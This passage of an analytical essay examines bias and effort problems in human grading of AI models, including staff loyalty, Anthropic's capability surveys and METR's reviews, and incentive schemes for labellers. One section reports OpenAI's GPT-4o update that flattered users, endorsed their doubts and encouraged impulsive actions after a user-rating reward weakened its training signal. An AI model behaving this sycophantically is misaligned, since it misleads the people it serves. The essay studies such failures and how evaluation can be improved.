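Those comparisons can also affect training. Meta's engineers often graded code from several models. Suppose two companies' agents are equally good, but loyalty leads engineers to choose their own company's patch 60% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score that company's patches 0.41 higher, the same gap as in the earlier example of a shared blind spot. Even if the companies' names are hidden from the reward model, it can learn to reward features that distinguish those patches, such as long comments.

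Decisions about releases and safety have the highest stakes, and a few people may make them, so the $10,000 in the earlier example need not be divided among 80,000 verdicts. Staff who want a launch to go ahead have a reason to rate the model highly, but if a high rating would bring stricter safety requirements, they have a reason to rate its abilities low. A company therefore can't correct for the conflict by subtracting the same amount from every score.

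Two cases, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, show how staff opinion has worked in such decisions. Both concern evaluation, not the use of staff opinions as training rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about training.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the experienced staff who try each new model by hand before launch said this one felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who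 had tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update, withdrew it within days and called the launch "the wrong call".

In this case, employees who stood to benefit from a successful launch raised doubts, while customers with no such stake approved. A conflict of interest evidently doesn't stop employees from noticing problems. It might have influenced how OpenAI weighed their doubts, but the company's account shows no sign of this, and good test results are an ordinary reason to launch.

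The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and its other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This part of the case does concern training, but the ratings came from users rather than staff.

Testers' doubts are hard to act on. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that models often seem odd during development and that it is difficult to say what is wrong with them. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers object to 3 of those and to 19 of the 95 sound ones. An update that testers object to then has a 14% chance of a serious fault, compared with 5% for updates overall. That is a good reason to delay a launch and investigate, even though 19 of the 22 updates they objected to were sound. A company can work out these figures for its own staff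 by recording testers' objections and what happened after each launch.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems of this kind, even when the evidence is subjective and other measurements look good. Setting this rule in advance helps because it leaves less discretion to people who are eager to launch.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has asked its staff whether a model is close to automating AI research, one of the thresholds in its safety policy. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the relevant automated tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

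Five of the 16 did not initially choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. However, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

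METR also criticised the survey's design. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

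METR had no reason to think that the follow-up messages put strong pressure on staff, although it saw only summaries of the messages. But following up with people on only one side can skew a result even without pressure. Suppose five of 16 people answer yes and eleven answer no, and two people in each group have misread the question. If the company checks with everyone, four people change their answers and there are still five yeses. If it checks only with those who said yes, two people change their answers and the count falls to three.

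METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this mostly on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. The survey seems to have supported a correct conclusion with weak evidence. Its faults could also have come from hurried design rather than a conflict of interest.

The next dispute was about how to describe a number. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they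 did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

METR had access to a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and said that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

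On the same day in November, METR published its own estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In the same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

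METR's estimate includes data from after the August report, so it can't show that the report was wrong. The private August figures are better evidence that the public wording was too reassuring. A conflict of interest would explain the wording, since Anthropic had a reason to prefer being below its threshold. But the wording could also reflect honest uncertainty, and Anthropic did give METR the figures that allowed it to object.

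By contrast, Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's estimate of a doubling, because research also depends on computing power for experiments, so progress doesn't speed up as much as the researchers do. Cotra roughly calculates that researchers may need to work about ten times faster for progress to double.

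METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and a survey it ran earlier in the year supports that caution. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers what they gained from AI, and seven claimed that it had made their work at least ten times more valuable on two or more measures. METR could see the resulting work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### Hiding which model wrote the code

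When engineers compare their company's agent with a rival's, the company can remove the names and shuffle the order. This works only if the engineers can't recognise their own agent, and people who use it every day may know it from its comments or pull request descriptions. The company can check by asking them to guess which agent is theirs. In 100 pairs, guessing at random gives about 50 right answers and rarely more than 60. If the engineers get 75 right, hiding the names has failed. The company could also remove the comments and descriptions, but then the engineers couldn't judge them.

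A company can measure the bias by showing the same patches to two groups of engineers, telling one group that the company's own agent wrote them and the other that a rival's did. Because the code is identical, a consistent difference in scores must come from the label. Suppose 100 engineers in each group score one patch, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A difference of half a point between the groups' averages would then be unlikely to be due to chance. The company would have to mislead some of its staff, and should tell them afterwards.

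Blinding is less useful when the decision is about a particular model. Before a launch, testers could compare unlabelled copies of the old and new versions without knowing which one the company hopes to release. But a survey about what Opus 4.6 can do has to name the model. Neutral wording, more precise answers and a larger sample, all of which METR recommended, are better remedies for such a survey. A company that follows up on answers should also contact all respondents, or a random selection from both sides of the question.

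### Outside graders

Outside graders don't have the shares or bonuses that employees do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also announces that METR will get access similar to an employee's.

Some ties remain even when these conditions are met. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but one member of its team had declined a job offer from the company. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its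 staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

The 2010 experiment on affiliation is a reason to take such ties seriously, since things other than money can bias judgement. But Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the August report. That disagreement shows METR's ties have not prevented it from criticising the company, though they may still have softened what it wrote.

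A company's control over the evidence may limit outside reviewers more than their personal ties do. When METR assessed the Claude Mythos 5.1 model before its release, it relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could veto publication of their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

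Grading code needs less access, because an outside engineer can judge a patch if she has the task, the project and its rules. The company can publish her verdict without revealing how it trained the agent. It can also use outsiders to check its staff. Suppose both groups judge the same 1,000 comparisons between the company's agent and a rival's, with the names showing, and staff prefer the company's agent in 58% of them, compared with 51% for outsiders. Loyalty could explain the gap, but so could the company's coding standards. If the gap disappears when the company hides the names, loyalty is the likelier explanation, as long as the engineers can't recognise their own agent.

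Outsiders have their own incentives and opinions. A contractor who wants more work has a reason to give the grades she thinks the client wants. If the client rates contractors by how often they agree with its engineers, it pays them to reproduce the bias it hired them to avoid. Outsiders can also lean one way without a financial stake. METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in its survey of technical workers. METR tentatively attributes this to its staff knowing that people overestimate such gains, but says they may also have overcorrected.

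### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosing that a company's own staff graded its agent can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed that people don't discount a biased adviser's advice enough, even when they know about the conflict. They also showed that disclosure can make the adviser more biased, either because she feels she has done her duty by admitting the conflict or because she exaggerates to make up for the discount she expects.

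Suppose an engineer owns shares in the company and doesn't disclose them. She scores the agent 0.5 points too high, and readers accept the score. If she has to disclose the shares, she scores the agent 1.2 points too high, and readers subtract 0.5. They then overestimate the agent by 0.7 points instead of 0.5.

Later research is more mixed. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had people advise clients on the value of jars of coins. They also found that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, but that competition between advisers may make disclosure unnecessary. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that laboratory experiments disagree, and argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers would not have that sign when an engineer sincerely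 overrates her company's agent.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not change how a score affects training. A reward of 8 from an engineer with shares in the company changes the agent as much as an 8 from anyone else. Disclosure can help only if the company acts on it before training, for example by keeping that engineer out of comparisons with rivals or by having someone without the same stake grade a sample of her work. METR took a similar step with the team member who had declined a job at Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

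## Effort and honesty when labelling is assigned work

An engineer with no stake in how good her company's agent looks may still do the labelling badly. She may put in little effort, for example by approving a patch after reading only its description. She may meet a target without serving its purpose, say by handing in five near-copies of one easy task because five are due on Friday. Or she may misreport on purpose, voting against the patch she thinks is better to push the agent toward her own coding style.

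Like other grading errors, careless labels do less harm if they are random than if engineers share a shortcut. Suppose attentive engineers again prefer the sound patch 90% of the time, but 30% of the labels come from engineers who didn't read the code. If those engineers choose at random, the sound patch still wins 78% of comparisons. If they all pick the tidier patch, and the flawed one is tidier, the sound patch wins only 63%. Once such labels make up more than 44% of the total, the flawed patch wins most comparisons. Bored engineers probably share shortcuts, such as preferring short code with a confident description.

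### Rewarding the countable part

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that rewarding the parts of a job an employer can measure can make the work worse, because it draws effort away from the parts the employer can't measure. For instance, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

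Writing training tasks is a job of this kind. Suppose an engineer needs four hours to write a task and another four to check it, which involves solving it in several ways and making sure the tests accept each valid solution. The company can count the tasks but can't easily see how thoroughly each was checked. In a 40-hour week, a quota of five tasks leaves the full four hours to check each one, a quota of eight leaves one hour, and a quota of ten leaves none.

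A bonus can have the same effect without a quota. If the company pays $100 per task, and each hour of writing therefore earns the engineer $25, she will spend an hour checking only if a sound test is worth more than $25 to her. Without the bonus, she loses no money by checking, so a little professional pride is enough to make her do it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can work better than any bonus on the measurable part of the work, if people will do some of the unmeasured part for its own sake. They also suggested giving easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. A company could have some engineers write tasks and others, with no quota, look for faults in them.

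Meta has set at least one target for feedback. According to The Information, a technology news site, Maher Saba asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week with MetaCode, Meta's in-house coding agent, and to submit corrections when it made mistakes. One change a week leaves plenty of time for care, but an engineer can also meet the target with a trivial request that the agent is sure to get right, which produces no corrections. The engineers in Applied AI received new tasks every week, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether they had to complete a fixed number.

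Some of Meta's engineers have gamed a poorly chosen measure before. Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, reports that when engineers learned managers would look at how many tokens they used, some ran AI tools just to raise the number. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion of them in 30 days, which would have cost about $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta presumably pays less. Orosz adds that managers had long used counts of code reviews and lines of code to argue for their own staff in performance reviews.

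This is a good reason to expect padding if label counts become one of the numbers, though it doesn't show that anyone has padded their labels. A manager with 50 engineers can't read much of what each one produces, so has to rely mostly on counts. Tronco reported in September that Meta was looking for new managers in the unit. If that gives each manager a smaller team, they could read a sample of the work instead.

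### Compulsion and the fear of replacement

A fixed salary works well only if people care about the unmeasured part of the job, and Meta's transfers probably made engineers care less. Gergely Orosz reports that neither the engineers nor their managers had a say in who moved. He also expects a long stay in the unit to harm an engineer's career. Tangermann reports in *Meta’s Super Expensive New AI Team Is Already a Complete Catastrophe* that employees who spoke to WIRED called the weekly tasks "soul-crushing", and that one said, "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden".

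Many engineers were looking for other jobs. A company that prepares people for technical interviews had far more sign-ups from Meta in May than a year earlier. Someone who expects to leave within months has less reason to worry about a reputation for careless work, and won't be there when the resulting agent goes into use.

Staff also had reason to think they were training their replacements. The Next Web reports that Zuckerberg and his senior team devised Project OT at a retreat in January 2026. Under the plan, AI agents would do much of the daily work, and small groups of "talent-dense" staff would supervise them. An internal presentation showed teams of three to five people doing the work of 10 to 20. One human-resources executive expected cuts at least as large as the roughly 25% that Meta had made three years earlier.

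Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg called off the second wave. Meta told reporters that the project had been a scenario-planning exercise, according to Outlook Business' *Meta wanted AI to replace humans*. The plan was still secret in May, but many employees were already convinced that the company's AI projects were partly meant to replace them, according to a Reuters passage quoted by Gergely Orosz. Bosworth had told staff in April that he wanted agents to "primarily do the work". The Next Web reports that in June Zuckerberg promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. That promise covered only about six months.

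An engineer who fears being replaced by the agent has little reason to sabotage her labels on her own. If 5,000 engineers label equal amounts and one spoils all of hers, she spoils 0.02% of the data, which would hardly delay the agent, and she could lose her job if her manager found out. Fear is more likely to make her look for another job or concentrate on the metrics that might protect her in the next round of cuts. Sabotage would make more sense for a large group acting together, but a plan shared by many people is hard to keep secret.

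No published account documents careless or sabotaged labels at Meta. The reports describe unhappy engineers. It is reasonable to infer that their unhappiness harmed the data, but many people do careful work in jobs they dislike.

The only claim about results comes from Saba, who runs the unit and so has an interest in reporting success. According to The Information, he said that engineers' use of MetaCode and their feedback on it had already improved the coding of Muse Spark 1.1. His claim covers engineers throughout Meta, most of whom had kept their ordinary jobs.

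### Letting another AI do the labelling

An engineer who finds grading tedious can paste both patches into an AI model and copy its verdict. Paid workers have done something similar. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text.

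That percentage doesn't apply to engineers at an AI company today. The workers were paid by the piece, so finishing faster raised their income, while salaried engineers gain only time or relief from boredom. Summarising also suited the models of the time, but today's models are far better at judging code, and the engineers have them open all day.

Verdicts copied from a model waste money, since a company can have a model grade a patch directly for about half a cent. If 200 engineers copy the same model, the company may also believe it has 200 independent opinions when it has only one, with the same blind spots in every label. If they copy the company's own model, the agent mostly learns preferences that model already has.

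If engineers copy output from a rival's model, the company may also have a legal problem. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and AI companies' terms of service often forbid using their models' output to build a competitor. In June, The Information reported strict limits on how Meta's Applied AI engineers could use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One memo told teams to pause some tasks in case the rivals' output got into Meta's training data, and warned of "serious escalations with partner companies". The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) adds that Meta still depended on these tools while building its own replacement.

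The memo shows that Meta saw a real risk of AI output entering its training data, but it doesn't show that engineers had passed off an AI's verdicts as their own. They could have used the tools openly to build tasks. Limits on rival tools also don't stop an engineer from asking Meta's own model for a verdict, and she has an extra reason to ask if her performance review counts the tokens she uses.

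A company could look for copied verdicts in keystroke records, as Veselovsky and colleagues did. Meta's recording software might have made this possible, but Meta had promised not to use the recordings to assess performance. A less intrusive check is to pick a few verdicts at random each week and ask the engineer which lines decided them. A company can still allow AI help if engineers record their own verdict first and note any change of mind.

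### Exaggerating a preference

Engineers may misreport deliberately without meaning any harm. An engineer who will work with the agent every day has a reason to pull it towards the style she likes, and may think this helps everyone. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that each labeller wants the trained model to suit her own preferences and will misreport them if that helps. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

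One of their examples applies well to code. Suppose one engineer cares only about brevity and a colleague cares only about comments. The agent can learn either a balanced style, which scores 0.5 on both qualities, or a terse style, which scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on comments. The company adds up the engineers' scores and trains the agent towards the style with the higher total.

| | Balanced style | Terse style |
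|---|---|---|
| First engineer, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second engineer | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **0.75** |
| First engineer, pretending to dislike comments | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second engineer | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0.50** | **0.75** |

If both engineers are honest, the agent learns the balanced style. But if the first engineer pretends to dislike comments as much as she likes brevity, the agent learns the terse style. Her real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and her colleague's falls from 0.5 to 0. To do this, she only has to vote against the patch with more comments whenever two are equally short, and each of those votes looks like ordinary taste.

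Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. That method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and then adds them up, so one person who claims very strong preferences can outweigh several with mild ones. A company that pools everyone's choices is less exposed, because one engineer among 100 supplies only 1% of the labels, however strong she claims her preferences are, and can tip only a close decision.

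Complete protection against dishonest labelling can make the result much worse for the labellers. The researchers show that without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k labellers, or a tenth for ten engineers. The proof relies on a theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one engineer can leave the other nine with no satisfaction. This is a worst case, and engineers who mostly agree would lose much less.

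The proposed compromise is to use the median instead of the average. Suppose two engineers prefer explicit code by 1 point of reward and a third prefers terse code by 1 point. The average preference is a third of a point for explicit code. If the third engineer exaggerates her preference to 5 points, the average becomes 1 point for terse code, but the median stays at 1 point for explicit code. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she would exaggerate by choosing the terse patch about 99% of the time instead of 73%.

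The full method takes a median for every quality of the code and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. The limit on a labeller's gain from misreporting then shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve it. But the method assumes that the agent can vary each quality independently, and in code it often can't. Adding comments, for example, makes a patch longer. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly each engineer feels. If the third engineer prefers the terse version because the explicit one writes passwords to a log, the median still goes against her.

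### Gold tasks

A gold task has a known answer, and the company mixes it in unannounced with other tasks to measure a grader's accuracy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract that pays a base wage plus a bonus for doing well enough on gold tasks. Its theory implies that the answer to a gold task must be certain and that the task must look like all the others.

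The researchers tested the second requirement on 90 people recruited through Prolific, who compared pairs of chatbot answers. Some gold questions were ordinary pairs about which a reward model was very confident. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common survey check for inattention. Results on the ordinary-looking questions predicted a person's accuracy on the rest of the work better than results on the instruction questions did.

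Graders who want the bonus will do just enough to get it. Suppose the bonus requires 45 correct answers on 50 gold tasks. An engineer who reads everything gets 95% right and passes 96% of the time. One who guesses on 40% of tasks passes less than 2% of the time. But one who guesses on 10% still passes about 66% of the time, and may think the saved effort is worth the risk.

Adding gold tasks helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because graders adjust their effort to the test. If their effort stayed the same, the role of luck in who passes would shrink exponentially as the number of gold tasks grew. Liu and colleagues prove that when graders adjust, the variance in who passes shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold tasks. Under that formula, going from 25 gold tasks to 100 reduces the variance by only about 58%.

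Gold tasks can't easily measure judgement, because their answers must be certain. An engineer may spot every planted bug and still be poor at telling which design will be hard to maintain. If a company chooses gold tasks by a reward model's confidence, a second model will probably do well on them too, so an engineer who lets an AI do her grading could pass with a nearly perfect score. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review candidate tasks. For code, a company could also use flaws that earlier models missed and a test later confirmed. It would have to replace these tasks often, since colleagues can warn one another about them.

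### Peer prediction

Peer prediction checks graders against each other, so the company doesn't need to know the right answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Paying people just for agreeing doesn't work. Suppose engineers approve 75% of patches, and a colleague approves 80% of the patches that one engineer approves and 60% of those she rejects. An engineer who has found a fault would then agree with her colleague more often by approving the patch.

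Under peer prediction, the company turns her verdict into a forecast of her colleague's and pays her for the forecast's accuracy. "Approve" counts as a forecast of 80% that the colleague will approve, and "reject" as a forecast of 60%. One suitable payment is

$10 × (1 − (outcome − forecast)²)

where the outcome is 1 if the colleague approves and 0 if not.

| Her verdict | Colleague approves | Colleague rejects |
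|---|---|---|
| Approve | $9.60 | $3.60 |
| Reject | $8.40 | $6.40 |

If she has found a fault, the chance that her colleague approves is 60%. Rejecting the patch earns her 0.6 × $8.40 + 0.4 × $6.40 = $7.60 on average, and approving it earns her 0.6 × $9.60 + 0.4 × $3.60 = $7.20. If she has found no fault, honesty again earns her 40 cents more. So if her colleague is honest, she earns the most on average by being honest too.

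However, if the engineers all approve every patch without reading the code, each verdict earns $9.60, compared with an average of $8.20 for honest work. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed paying graders for how often they agree on the same task, minus how often their verdicts match on unrelated tasks. Engineers who approve everything match 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Honest engineers agree 70% of the time on the same patch and match 62.5% of the time on unrelated ones, so they earn a little.

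Neither version solves the problem of a shared blind spot. Suppose a specialist finds a timing attack and knows that her colleague has a 90% chance of approving the patch. Under the payments in the table, she earns an average of $8.20 for reporting the flaw and $9.00 for approving the patch, so she loses 80 cents by giving the company the information it most needs.

### The Bayesian truth serum

A method that Drazen Prelec published in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) can reward people for an honest minority view. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

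score = ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 30% of engineers recognise a flaw in a patch and expect 30% of their colleagues to report it. The other 70% see no flaw and expect only 10% to report one. The geometric mean of these predictions is about 14%, so "flawed" scores ln(0.30 / 0.14), or about 0.8, while "sound" scores about −0.2. The specialists who saw the flaw score higher than the majority, although a simple vote would have overruled them.

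The method assumes that people start with the same beliefs about their colleagues and treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. It also needs many answers to the same question, and a training patch may get only one or two. A company could use it for a few important questions, such as whether a rubric should reward a particular habit, but it would be impractical for 80,000 separate verdicts.

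### Salaries, volunteers and promotion

Gold-task bonuses and peer prediction both rely on graders being motivated by what each label earns them. Companies rarely pay salaried engineers per label. Even if they did, an engineer who grades 40 patches a day would earn only $16 a day from the 40 cents per patch that honesty is worth under peer prediction, which is very little beside a senior engineer's salary. A company can still use the scores to give more weight to accurate graders, show people what they missed, and notice when someone's accuracy drops after months of the same work.

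Promotion matters more to engineers than small bonuses, and credit for good labelling would address the worry that time in the unit harms a career. But if the credit depends on the number of labels or the gold-task score, engineers will work towards that number. A promotion committee could instead read a random sample of each candidate's labels and the written reasons for them. This is slower and less exact than counting, but it gives candidates a reason to label everything carefully, since they don't know which labels the committee will read.

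Making the work voluntary addresses motivation more directly, because people who dislike it can leave before they become careless. Meta had at least one engineer who enjoyed it. Orosz reports that outside companies attract developers to similar work by offering more than $100 an hour, so some people with the right skills will choose it. But there would be fewer volunteers, and they might share tastes that their colleagues don't, such as unusual enthusiasm for AI-written code. Limiting the work to a few months and guaranteeing engineers a return to their old team might attract a wider range of people.

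None of the accounts of Meta compares the labels of volunteers with those of engineers who had no choice. A company that has already transferred engineers could make this comparison by giving a randomly chosen half of them the option to return to their old teams. It could then compare the gold-task accuracy of those who chose to stay with that of the other half, who had to stay.
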